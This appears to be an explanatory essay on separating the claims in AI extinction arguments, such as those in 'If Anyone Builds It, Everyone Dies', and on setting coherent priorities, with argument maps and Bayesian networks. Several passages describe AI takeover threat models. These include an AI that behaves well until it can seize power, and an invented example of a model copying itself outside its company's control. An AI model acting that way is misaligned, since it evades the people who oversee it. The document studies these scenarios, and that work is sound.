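# Splitting bundled AI risk arguments into separate claims and setting priorities on partial agreement

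## What a bundled AI risk argument is and what splitting it should achieve

A bundled argument presents several separable claims as one, so people accept or reject them together. Many arguments for AI risk combine a forecast of how fast AI will advance, a judgement about how hard it is to control, an account of the damage it could do, and a proposal for government action. Each of these claims can be right or wrong regardless of the others. Splitting the bundle means stating each claim separately, judging it on its own evidence, and working out what someone who accepts only some of the claims has reason to do.

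A prominent recent example of a bundled argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) outlines their case. Engineers build a modern AI system with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs are good, rather than designing it part by part. Nobody can tell from the weights what the system will pursue. Training therefore shapes goals only indirectly. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sweetness, which they now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI far smarter than people would persistently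 pursue its own odd goals and would win any conflict, much as the chess engine Stockfish beats every human although no one can predict its moves.

On the book's website, *March to Stop Superintelligence* predicts that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. It calls for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggests that such a treaty might ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, require advance reporting of runs above 10^22, and put under international monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It describes the numbers as best guesses and the draft as an illustration.

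### Three propositions in one book

Critics of the book have tended to treat all this as "a package deal". That is the complaint of Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, where IABIED stands for the book's title. Kendiukhov splits the package into three propositions:

1. The arguments in the book, or most of them, are sound.
2. The title claim is true.
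3. The recommendation to shut AI development down, by the means the authors propose, is correct.

Kendiukhov observes that many critics reject the title claim and the shutdown mainly because they dislike the arguments. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Someone who predicts rain because a knee aches may still be right. Kendiukhov finds the arguments valid, but thinks the title claim would hold even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because humanity would still have to solve many hard and varied problems at once, under time pressure. This doesn't follow from the logical point alone. When an argument fails, its conclusion may still be true but has less support, and whether the remaining 5% can support the title claim depends a good deal on which 5% it is.

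A reader can also accept much of an argument and reject its thesis. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed with most of the book's opening part and thought its first two parts were the best available introduction to the subject for a general audience, but he rejected the book's thesis. Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, is sympathetic to the title claim when it is limited to current techniques, but objects to it without that condition. He expects many chances to reduce the risk in the years before superintelligence, so he prefers incremental measures to a shutdown. He would fully back the weaker thesis that it is unclear whether humanity will survive and that AI developers are not on track to show that their systems are safe.

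People can want a shutdown without believing the title claim. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a halt mainly because they fear AI takeover. They say it would also help against mass unemployment, misuse by malicious actors and instability between states, and that people who don't worry about takeover might support it for those reasons. Someone who believes the title claim can also oppose a shutdown. The philosopher William MacAskill, who does not accept the claim, has objected that a halt is extremely unlikely, that stopping the leading developers could let the laggards catch up, and that the idea draws attention away from more concrete work. These objections don't depend on whether superintelligence would kill anyone, although they carry less weight for a person who is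 sure that it would.

### Two opposite errors

A premise is a claim offered in support of a conclusion. "The shop shuts at six, so we are too late" has one stated premise and one unstated, that it is already past six. The title claim has several premises, and a 2025 review in Lawfare counted three open questions among them. Bundling makes two opposite mistakes about premises more likely.

One mistake is to drop every concern because one premise or proposal fails. In a comment on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MacAskill described trying to persuade a wealthy acquaintance to fund AI safety. The acquaintance took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending in the field. But he equated "AI safety" with "stop AI development", which he thought would never happen and was annoyed to hear about. He therefore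 dismissed research on testing, monitoring and alignment too, although it doesn't require a halt. This is one person's recollection of a private conversation, so it doesn't establish how common the mistake is, but it does show that the mistake can lose the field a lot of funding.

Bundled AI risk arguments can mistakenly treat different causes of harm as one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that pursues wrong goals on its own from harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and notes that these may not have the same causes or safeguards. Someone who becomes convinced that AI goals are easy to control has learned very little about whether a terrorist could use an obedient AI to design a pathogen.

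Readers can wrongly assume that someone who rejects one claim in a bundle also rejects the others. When Rob Bensinger of MIRI read MacAskill's critical review of the book, he thought MacAskill was broadly content with how AI development was going. After talking with Shlegeris, Bensinger came to think that MacAskill disputed the book's title claim but probably shared most of the beliefs that mattered for decisions, such as the need for governments to get involved and to monitor computing power. MacAskill confirmed some of this, saying that he wanted society to have the option of slowing AI down and that he did not oppose the monitoring.

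The opposite mistake is to accept a whole programme because one of its premises is convincing. A reader might be persuaded that nobody can read an AI's goals from its weights, but this is not evidence for the programme's other claims. The programme includes restrictions on AI research, which Scher and colleagues defend on the grounds that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, so a limit on computation alone would soon stop working. It also assumes that states can find the chips that already exist and that the United States and China could reach an agreement.

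Clara Collier, a reviewer who is herself worried about superintelligence, saw a milder version of the same mistake in the book's reception: a temptation to embrace it because anything that draws attention to AI risk must be good. In *More Was Possible*, Collier (2025) answers that "mildly different stories of AI takeover" lead to substantively different research and policy agendas. These agendas can conflict, so two people with the same fear could fund projects that work against each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue in *AI Survival Stories* that if a worldwide ban is the likeliest way for humanity to survive powerful AI, safety work should aim to turn an AI accident into support for a ban. Preventing smaller accidents then has a hidden drawback, since it removes the shock that might bring the ban about. If survival instead depends on catching and disabling dangerous systems,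 safety work should focus entirely on preventing accidents.

### Terms for judging claims one at a time

*Credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Credences allow for positions between belief and disbelief, which several readers of the book have wanted. *Book Review*, a long discussion on the forum LessWrong, would add "probably" before "dies" in the book's title and otherwise agrees. MacAskill gives a range of 1% to 40% for existential risk from AI takeover. *Partial acceptance* means giving high probability to some claims in a bundle and low probability to others, and it is an ordinary position to hold.

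*Conditional probability* is the probability that one claim is true assuming another is, such as the chance of missing a flight if the train to the airport is late. The "if" in the book's title makes it a conditional claim. Someone might think there is only a 10% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence, but a 90% chance that everyone dies if somebody does. That person nearly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the title, but puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%.

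*Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as a 50% chance that AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher by 2030. According to Shlegeris, Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on timelines. Showing that superintelligence is fifty years away would therefore not refute their argument, though the condition about current techniques might well no longer hold by then.

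*Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make advanced AI pursue what its makers intend. For example, a developer might reward an AI for signs of human approval, intending to make it helpful. The AI Frontiers summary describes a scenario in which such a system, once it has more power than in training, drugs people so that they express happiness. Alignment difficulty includes how likely training is to go wrong in this way and how easily developers could notice and correct it. How soon such a system will exist is a separate question about timelines.

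*Existential catastrophe* means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, but writers disagree about which outcomes count. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world where AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives. Someone who includes that world will report a higher probability of catastrophe from the same forecast. Catastrophes also differ in how they happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, an open takeover by AI, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken economic and political structures until a shock brings an irreversible collapse. Someone can think a decisive catastrophe is far-fetched but still consider an accumulative one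 likely.

### Three tests of coherent priorities

Partial acceptance is respectable only if the parts fit together. A person's priorities are coherent when they pass three tests.

**The credences obey the rules of probability.** The credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 100%, and the credence that two claims are both true can't exceed the credence in either one. Someone who gives a 10% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence and a 30% chance that superintelligence kills everyone has broken the second rule, because superintelligence can't kill everyone unless someone builds it.

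**Each priority can be traced to claims the person accepts.** Shlegeris meets this test because he derives his preference for incremental measures from rejecting a specific claim, that developments between now and superintelligence will make no difference to the outcome. A donor would fail it if they worried only that terrorists will use AI to make pathogens, but paid for research into hidden goals in AI systems because that is what safety donors do.

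**A priority should change only when those claims, the values at stake or the policy's downsides change.** Scher and colleagues list the downsides of their proposed halt as useful AI that never gets built, some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, secrets leaked through inspections, and losses to industry and financial markets. A supporter could reasonably drop the halt, without changing her credence in any of the claims, if she learned that these downsides were twice as large as she had assumed or came to care more about patients whom faster AI progress might have cured. Finding the halt's advocates condescending would not be a good reason to drop it.

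A person can meet all three tests with a credence in catastrophe of either 1% or 99%. The tests detect bad connections between beliefs and actions, but they can miss a badly mistaken belief.

### Separable claims can still depend on each other

Collier objects to splitting the argument at all. She writes that the book's proposals for monitoring chips "aren't neatly separable" from its authors' beliefs about AI. The proposals follow from a specific picture, in which a single superintelligence arises that no other system can monitor or counter, and it improves its own code until the amount of hardware it has hardly matters. Kendiukhov treats the claims as distinct while Collier treats them as joined, but both can be right because they have different relations between the claims in mind.

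Two claims are *logically separable* when every combination of true and false is possible. They are *statistically independent* when learning that one is true should not change the credence in the other; otherwise they are *dependent*. The example here uses two claims: that AI will leap from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a year, and that a global halt is the best policy. The credences below are invented for illustration.

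| | A halt is best | Another policy is better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden leap | 24% | 6% | 30% |
| Gradual progress | 14% | 56% | 70% |
| Total | 38% | 62% | 100% |

No cell is empty, so the claims are logically separable, but they are far from independent. The probability that a halt is best is 24/30, or 80%, given a sudden leap, and 14/70, or 20%, given gradual progress. If the claims were independent, it would be 38% in both rows. Anyone who treated them as independent would multiply 30% by 38% and get about 11% for both being true, less than half of the 24% in the table. Independence does imply separability, because if two uncertain claims are independent, none of the four cells can be empty.

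The claims people hold together are a poor guide to which claims depend on each other. MacAskill remarks that someone could consistently put the chance of ruin at 10% and still think a global moratorium is the only workable way to lower it, but that he knows nobody who holds this view. Scher and colleagues come close to arguing for it. They maintain that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt they propose, though they are more pessimistic about alignment than that figure suggests. People may hold two claims together because one is evidence for the other, or because they picked up both from the same book or friends. In the second case, changing their mind about one is no reason to revise the other.

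Splitting an argument starts with writing out its claims, including those it needs but leaves unstated. The next steps are to map which claims depend on which, assign them conditional probabilities, and check for errors that can arise when multiplying those probabilities. After that, one can look for the claims that would change a mind or a decision and use the results to set priorities, first for one person, then for a group whose members accept different claims, and finally for people whose forecasts are directly opposed.

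## Writing out the stated and unstated claims

Writing out an argument takes five steps:

1. Fix the exact conclusion.
2. List the premises the author states.
3. Add the unstated premises that the conclusion needs.
4. Split any sentence that makes two claims.
5. Label each claim as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value.

Careful people can follow these steps on the same text and still produce different lists of claims. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is good for practice because reviewers have published several lists of its claims, and MIRI has published its own version of the argument.

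### Fixing the conclusion

The title claim depends on what "superintelligence" means, as well as on its condition about current techniques. In the Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes the book describing superintelligence both as an AI "smarter than humanity collectively" and as one that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. An AI that meets only the second description could be a better chemist than any chemist and a better strategist than any general, yet still be less capable than all the world's chemists and generals working together. The title claim is harder to defend for that AI, so a reader should choose a definition before judging the claim.

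The strength of the conclusion varies too. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone "will die". MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction "the expected outcome" and reports that MIRI's research leaders put its probability above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. A reader who puts the probability at 60% rejects both Yudkowsky and Soares's claim and the research leaders' estimate, but might well agree that extinction is the expected outcome.

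After the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the case as explicit premises, Rob Bensinger wrote a version with a different conclusion. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), he concludes that early "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do, will very likely kill all humans. One commenter asked whether the comparison was to the average person, the best in a hundred thousand, or all of humanity combined. These levels could be years of AI progress apart.

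The call for a halt is a separate conclusion that needs additional premises, such as that someone will build the AI in question if there is no halt.

### Finding what the author left out

In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a 2025 review for the magazine The Argument, Kelsey Piper finds three explicit and two implicit premises in the book. Kraus lists three questions he thinks the book leaves open. The table matches each premise with the nearest question.

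| Premise in Piper's list | Piper's verdict | Nearest question in Kraus's review |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to | Accepts it | Would misaligned AI succeed in overthrowing humanity? |
| Explicit: it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect | Uncertain | How hard is alignment? |
| Explicit: all existing plans to prevent this are doomed | Not proved | Partly alignment, partly what happens beforehand |
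| Implicit: there is no near-term way to build superintelligence without long-term goals | Barely argued, and the main point of intelligent disagreement | None |
| Implicit: it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs | Not proved | What will happen before the first superhuman AI? |

One way to find an unstated premise is to assume the stated ones are all true and try to imagine the conclusion being false. For example, an argument might state that a superintelligence could kill everyone if it wanted to, and that nobody can control what an AI wants. Even if both premises are true, people might still survive if the AI wanted only to answer the question in front of it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a superintelligence will have long-term goals.

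The next step is to look for a defense of that premise elsewhere. MIRI devotes a section to it, arguing that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. An AI that has to finish a large engineering project will meet obstacles, so it needs both the skill to work around them and a disposition to keep going. MIRI also says that a "wait and see" approach is probably not survivable. The book also discusses goals, and Kraus quotes its claim that a mind "trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". But that doesn't show that nobody could build a superintelligence without long-term goals, which is the claim Piper wanted to see defended.

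### Why two careful readers split one book differently

Piper listed everything a reader must believe to accept the book's whole programme, so she included the premise about waiting. That premise supports an immediate ban but has no bearing on whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Kraus looked for what nobody yet knows, so all three of his questions are about how the world works. They don't cover his closing remark that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high, which is a value judgement.

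Each split hides a disagreement that the other shows. Piper accepts that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, largely by analogy with how easily a parent can outwit a five-year-old. The analogy works only if superior planning is enough to win, which Kraus doubts. An AI might fail to steal its own weights from a company with tight security, or to start a pandemic if biology laboratories were equally careful. Cheap language models could monitor its messages, and billions of other AI agents might get in its way. Someone could agree with Piper about an AI far beyond all of humanity and with Kraus about one only somewhat smarter than the best scientists, but Piper's premise doesn't distinguish between the two.

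Kraus's list has no separate place for doubts that AI will have long-term goals. One reader might expect AI companies to build a much better ChatGPT that never pursues anything beyond its answers. Another might expect AI to have long-term goals and think that ordinary training will get them right. Both would tell Kraus that alignment is easy, but only the first reader has a reason to oppose the autonomous agents that companies are now building, because that reader is counting on AI without goals.

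Piper's position shows why the list is worth making. She accepts only one of the five premises outright but still wants governments to ban companies from building superintelligence, because she thinks no company has the right to take that risk for everyone else.

### Splitting and labelling

A sentence makes two claims if one part could be true while the other is false. Piper's second premise needs splitting because it combines the claim that a superintelligence won't care about human survival with the claim that whatever it does care about will lead it to kill everyone. Bensinger splits the part about caring into three claims: AI won't share human values if nobody tries to instil them, giving an early system all of those values is almost impossible, and giving it just enough of them to be safe is also very difficult. A reader can accept the first two but reject the third, and the title claim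 then loses support that it needs.

Another of Bensinger's premises is that a breakthrough in alignment or in global coordination is very unlikely before STEM-level AGI arrives. This premise combines two forecasts and fails if either is wrong. Diplomats and engineers would have quite different reasons for doubting it.

Splitting can be too coarse or too fine. Cappelen and colleagues analyse an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone who rejects the second premise could have almost any of the objections in Kraus's review in mind. Jonathan Erhardt's *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* has at least sixteen numbered lines. One of them says that gradient descent, the process that adjusts an AI's weights, is similar to the process it is compared to in the argument. In the book Kraus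 reviews, that process is evolution. Kraus disputes the similarity, arguing that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes, so the claim is worth listing separately. There is no need to split a claim further if everyone who accepts one part also accepts the rest.

The five labels come from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of public arguments about AI. A *definition* states what a term means or what counts as an instance of it. A *present fact* states that something is or was the case, so this label also covers claims about the past. A *forecast* states that something will happen, without explaining why. A *causal claim* states that one thing produces, prevents or changes another. A *value* states that something is good, bad, desirable or undesirable.

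One reasonable list for the book looks like this:

| Claim | Type | Argued in the book? | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task | Definition | Stated | Both conclusions |
| Nobody can read an AI's goals from its weights | Present fact | Yes | Both |
| Training AI to succeed at long, hard tasks gives it long-term goals | Causal | Partly | Both |
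| Current training methods will not make it care about human survival | Causal | Yes | Both |
| Almost any other goal would lead a superintelligence to kill everyone if it could | Causal | Yes | Both |
| A superintelligence could overcome all human defences | Causal | Yes | Both |
| Safety methods that work on AI too weak to take over will fail on the first AI that can | Causal | Partly | Both |
| Somebody will build superintelligence unless governments stop them | Forecast | Yes | The halt |
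| No clear warning will come in time to act on it | Forecast | Barely | The halt |
| It is better to halt too early than too late | Value | Barely | The halt |

The last two rows come from Piper's premise about waiting, which contains both a forecast and a value judgment. Listing claims this way makes the case look more like a proof than it is. Bensinger warns that people expect ruin because of many separate pieces of evidence, which differ from person to person, so refuting the claim in one row may change a believer's mind less than you would expect from the table.

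### What podcast guests leave unsaid

Koçak and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews often run for two or three hours. They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then extracted every conclusion with its premises. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did this separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their outputs and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 episode-speaker combinations, where a guest who appeared twice counts twice.

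Two doctoral students checked the extraction by writing out the arguments in thirty randomly chosen summaries and then reviewing the models' versions. Both accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, and neither found anything invented.

The arguments for 76% of the conclusions had at least one unstated premise. Guests left out only about 5% of their forecasts and 9% of their facts, but 32% of their causal claims, 40% of their definitions and 42.5% of their values. When looking for an argument's missing premises, it therefore makes sense to start with the author's values and definitions.

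The study then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones in three debates: whether AI could cause human extinction, how it will affect jobs, and how it will affect human relationships, including through AI companions. The extinction debate produced 9,182 pairs. The study used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions in each pair. If not, the models searched for the conflicting premises and marked some of the conflicts as *root disagreements*, meaning ones that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The table shows the average make-up of the root disagreements.

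| Type of claim | Extinction | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Value | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

In the extinction debate, facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the root disagreements. The guests agreed fairly well about what AI is like now and much less about how it will develop and why. Values mattered more in the companionship debate, where guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be a good one. That debate was small, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Value disagreements were more common in it than the mix of premises would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant.

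### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One pair in the study is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concludes that catastrophic AI risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects developers to build something as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as they go, much as engineers made jet engines safer over decades. He also thinks that if some AIs go rogue, people can use the good ones against them.

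Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. He compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. He says such safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more while modifying itself. The models added his unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely.

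The models found seven clashes and called three of them roots:

- **Forecast:** will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **Causal:** can many well-behaved AIs make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- **Present fact:** does the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to each new technology, apply to risks that allow no second chance?

The other four clashes, including the one between the jet engine and the perpetual motion machine, follow from the forecast. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, so Koçak and colleagues conclude that the men's dispute isn't about values and reduces to three researchable questions.

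This is much clearer than two long interviews, but parts of it are doubtful. The causal and factual roots both have LeCun disagreeing with the same premise of Yampolskiy's, that existential risks allow no second chance. If someone showed that people could recover from an AI takeover attempt, both disagreements might disappear, so they may be the same disagreement. The two conclusions also may not conflict. An airline passenger can believe both that engineers manage the risk of crashes well and that nobody can guarantee there will never be another. LeCun and Yampolskiy may therefore disagree about how much safety is enough when one failure could kill everyone. That disagreement is partly about values, and the models did not list it.

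### Why the label matters

The label shows what kind of work could settle a disagreement about the claim. Measurement can settle a dispute about a present fact, and experiments can narrow a dispute about causes. Two sides that disagree about a definition can agree on a wording or use two different words. Evidence alone cannot settle a dispute about values, but people can still bargain or find a policy that respects both positions.

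People can settle some forecasts by waiting to see what happens. The takeover story in the book assumes that the developer of a superhuman AI will do no real safety testing and that the world will have no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds these assumptions seriously implausible once AI is that capable. As AI approaches that level, anyone can check whether developers are testing it and governments are regulating it. Waiting is less useful for the forecast that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to see it come true. People have to look for earlier events on which the two sides make different predictions.

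Another dispute in the podcast study was about values, so evidence could not have settled it. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest this kind of result. He prefers real human interaction and objects to replacing it, and he could consistently still object if the figure were 100%. Many disputes involve both facts and values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely, which economists can study. They also disagree about whether a change that helps people on average but harms many calls for emergency action, which is a question of values.

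### How far to trust the podcast study

The findings describe the guests of one podcast, whose host chooses them and tends to ask about science and technology. Voters or legislators might disagree about values far more often. The students checked only the extraction of arguments from model-written summaries, not the disagreements, where the models were less consistent. In the extinction debate, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict in 74% of cases but placed it in exactly the same premises in only 60%. When they found the same conflict, they usually agreed on its type.

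The unstated premises are inferences. The models supplied whatever would make each guest's argument work, on the assumption that the guest was reasoning coherently, so a guest who had reasoned badly would appear to hold an extra belief. The 76% figure partly reflects that assumption.

Another objection is that guests may hide the values that really divide them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models do recover unstated values, and that forecasters who debated AI risk for months also disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. This helps, but a model can only infer a value that the spoken argument depends on. Piper reports that some people at AI companies believe it would be good for "superior" AIs to replace humans. If such a person went on the podcast and argued only that AI is easy to control, the study would record a causal claim and miss that value. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge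 that they analyse the reasons people express, which may not be the reasons that convinced those people.

The five types also leave out important disagreements about what counts as good evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for extinction risk as untestable, while Yudkowsky describes a specific way an AI could escape. The models labelled this a factual disagreement, but the two men also seem to have different standards for taking a prediction seriously. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no separate label for such cases.

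### Telling a fair reconstruction from a strawman

Someone who fills in an argument's unstated premise can make the argument look foolish by choosing a bad one. The simplest way to check whether the argument needs the premise is to delete it and see whether the conclusion still follows. Andreessen also calls the case for extinction risk self-contradictory, because it imagines an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. This is a strawman of at least MIRI's argument, since MIRI says explicitly that the danger doesn't require the AI to misunderstand anything. The argument works just as well if the AI understands perfectly what people meant and doesn't care.

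A premise can also be on the right subject but too strong. In her review, Collier attributed to the book a belief in "FOOM", the idea that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence extremely fast. Max Harms of MIRI objected to her review in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), and Collier agreed in a comment on his reply that she had chosen the most extreme formulation and that it was inaccurate. She still held the weaker claim that the book's scenario needs a radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. Kraus also suspected an unstated premise about a sharp jump in ability, and Piper thought the weakest part of the book was the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Since three critical readers noticed a gap in the same place, the book probably did leave something out.

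Even Collier's weaker premise may be stronger than necessary. MIRI argues that an AI with no real chance of taking over is in a fundamentally different situation from one that has such a chance, and that a clever AI would behave well until it had that chance. If so, the crucial change is in the AI's opportunities, and it could come after years of gradual progress. Gradual progress would still help LeCun's side, because developers could learn more from each generation before the dangerous one. It is fairest to write down the weakest premise that supports the conclusion, so the premise in the list above is only that safety methods will fail on the first AI able to take over. Supporters of an argument should usually be able to recognise such a premise as their own. If they reject it, they should explain how the conclusion follows without it.

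## Mapping which claims depend on which

An *argument map* is a diagram of which claims support, require or undermine which others. Unlike a list of claims, it shows whether the whole argument fails if one claim is false, or whether the other claims still support the conclusion nearly as well.

### The parts of an argument map

Suppose someone argues that an AI company will lose control of a copy of its best model within five years. An invented map of the argument, written as an indented list, might look like this:

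- **Conclusion: within five years, a copy of the company's best model will be running outside its control.**
  - *Escape*, which needs both of these:
    - The model tries to copy itself to an outside computer.
      - Support: an earlier version tried to do so in a test.
        - Objection: the testers had told it to survive at any cost.
      - Support: a system can pursue most goals better if nobody can switch it off.
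    - The company's security fails to stop the model.
  - *Theft*, which needs both of these:
    - A foreign intelligence agency tries to steal the model.
    - The company's security fails to stop the agency.

*Linked premises* work only together. The model can't escape unless it tries and the security fails, so refuting either premise rules out an escape.

*Separate supports* are independent reasons for the same claim. The test result and the general point about goals are each a reason to think the model will try to escape. If the test proves worthless, the general point is as strong as before.

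An objection can target a claim or the reasoning behind it. The objection about the testers makes the test a poor reason to think the model will try to escape, but leaves open whether it will. Evidence that the model had passed up thousands of easy chances to escape would count against the claim itself.

*Alternative routes* are different ways for the conclusion to come true. Proving that the model will never try to escape doesn't show that the company will keep control of it, because spies may still steal it.

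People who disagree about an argument may have different ideas of how its claims depend on each other. In the earlier list of claims for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the claims are linked, because the conclusion needs every one. Kendiukhov thinks the title claim would hold even if 95% of the book's specific arguments failed, which makes sense only if most of them are separate supports or alternative routes to the conclusion. Refuting one premise defeats an argument whose premises are linked, but barely weakens one that has twenty separate supports.

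### From a diagram of disagreements to MTAIR

The best-known map of the AI risk debate is a diagram in the blog post *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019). It shows the questions that divide alignment researchers, with arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" leading from each question to other questions, possible disasters and research approaches.

One question is whether the first AI to match people at almost all economically relevant mental work will behave like a single agent with goals or consist of many specialised services. Someone who expects an agent has more reason to fear a catastrophic failure that nobody can recognise in advance, and so to demand something close to a proof of safety. If they expect services instead, they have more reason to rely on correcting mistakes as they appear. That takes time, so it also depends on whether AI will improve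 in a sudden jump.

The arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", not strict logical implications. Claims with no arrow between them may still be related. When a reader asked about a missing arrow, the reply was that the connection wasn't strong enough for the diagram's "clutter budget".

In 2021 a team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander began presenting a much larger version, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project. Cottier was a member. The team's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes these main parts, or modules:

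| Module | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What do precedents such as human evolution suggest about machine intelligence? |
| Paths to high-level machine intelligence | Which technologies could lead there, and how soon? |
| Takeoff | Will abilities jump or grow gradually, and will AI improve itself? |
| Learned optimisation | Will training produce systems that pursue goals of their own? |
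| Safety research | Which research could make such systems safer? |
| Failure modes | Could AI take over, or could people lose control little by little? |

Modules contain smaller questions, and arrows connect questions across modules. An arrow means that information about one question should change the estimate for another, whether or not one thing causes the other. For example, whether advanced AI will be an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. If it will try, whether it can succeed affects the chance of a very fast takeoff, and so the chance of catastrophe.

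The team planned to turn this map into a quantitative model. Experts would supply probabilities, which users could replace with their own. The software would then run a Monte Carlo simulation, generating many possible futures and counting how often each outcome occurred. A funder could see how the value of a safety project changed if computer hardware improved faster than expected.

Collecting the probabilities was hard because two experts who give a date for "high-level machine intelligence" may mean different things by it. The team therefore began with a method from anthropology, in which people sort cards into groups and explain their choices. The cards bore AI safety terms. When the team described this work, they had tried the method only among themselves and hadn't found a clear way to summarise the results.

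The project did produce a working numerical model, but of a much smaller argument. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* (2023) presents an interactive version of Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise case for risk from power-seeking AI. Users can enter their own probabilities, compare them with those of expert reviewers, and give weight to broader considerations such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. A few reviewers' results are blank because those reviewers were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

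This model only partly accounts for dependence between premises. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, which covers the most obvious connections. But the model treats the uncertainty about each premise as independent, even though a reviewer who is unusually pessimistic about one premise will probably be pessimistic about the others. The article acknowledges that the independence assumption is probably wrong.

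The article's best evidence that such models can help comes from a dispute about old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about how to retire them. After a shared model was introduced, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, which California then wrote into law. This is one case, and the cost of removing a platform is far easier to measure than the probability of an AI takeover.

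### How a map becomes a Bayesian network

A *Bayesian network* is a map with probabilities attached. Each claim is a *node*. An arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probability depends directly on the first, which is called its *parent*. The arrows cannot form a loop. Each node has a *conditional probability table*, which lists its probability for every combination of its parents' values.

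*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Valentin Meyer's master's thesis, uses the standard example of a wet lawn. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 if it has rained and the sprinkler has been on, 0.80 after rain alone, 0.90 after the sprinkler alone, and 0.01 after neither. These four numbers form the table for the node "the grass is wet".

The probability of any complete set of outcomes is the product of each node's probability given its parents:

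P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Two routes on the map of the AI company depend on security. A simple network for it has a node for weak security, with arrows to theft and escape. The numbers are again invented.

| | Security is weak (50%) | Security is strong (50%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies steal the model | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| The model escapes | 40% | 10% | 25% |
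| At least one of these happens | 76% | 19% | 47.5% |

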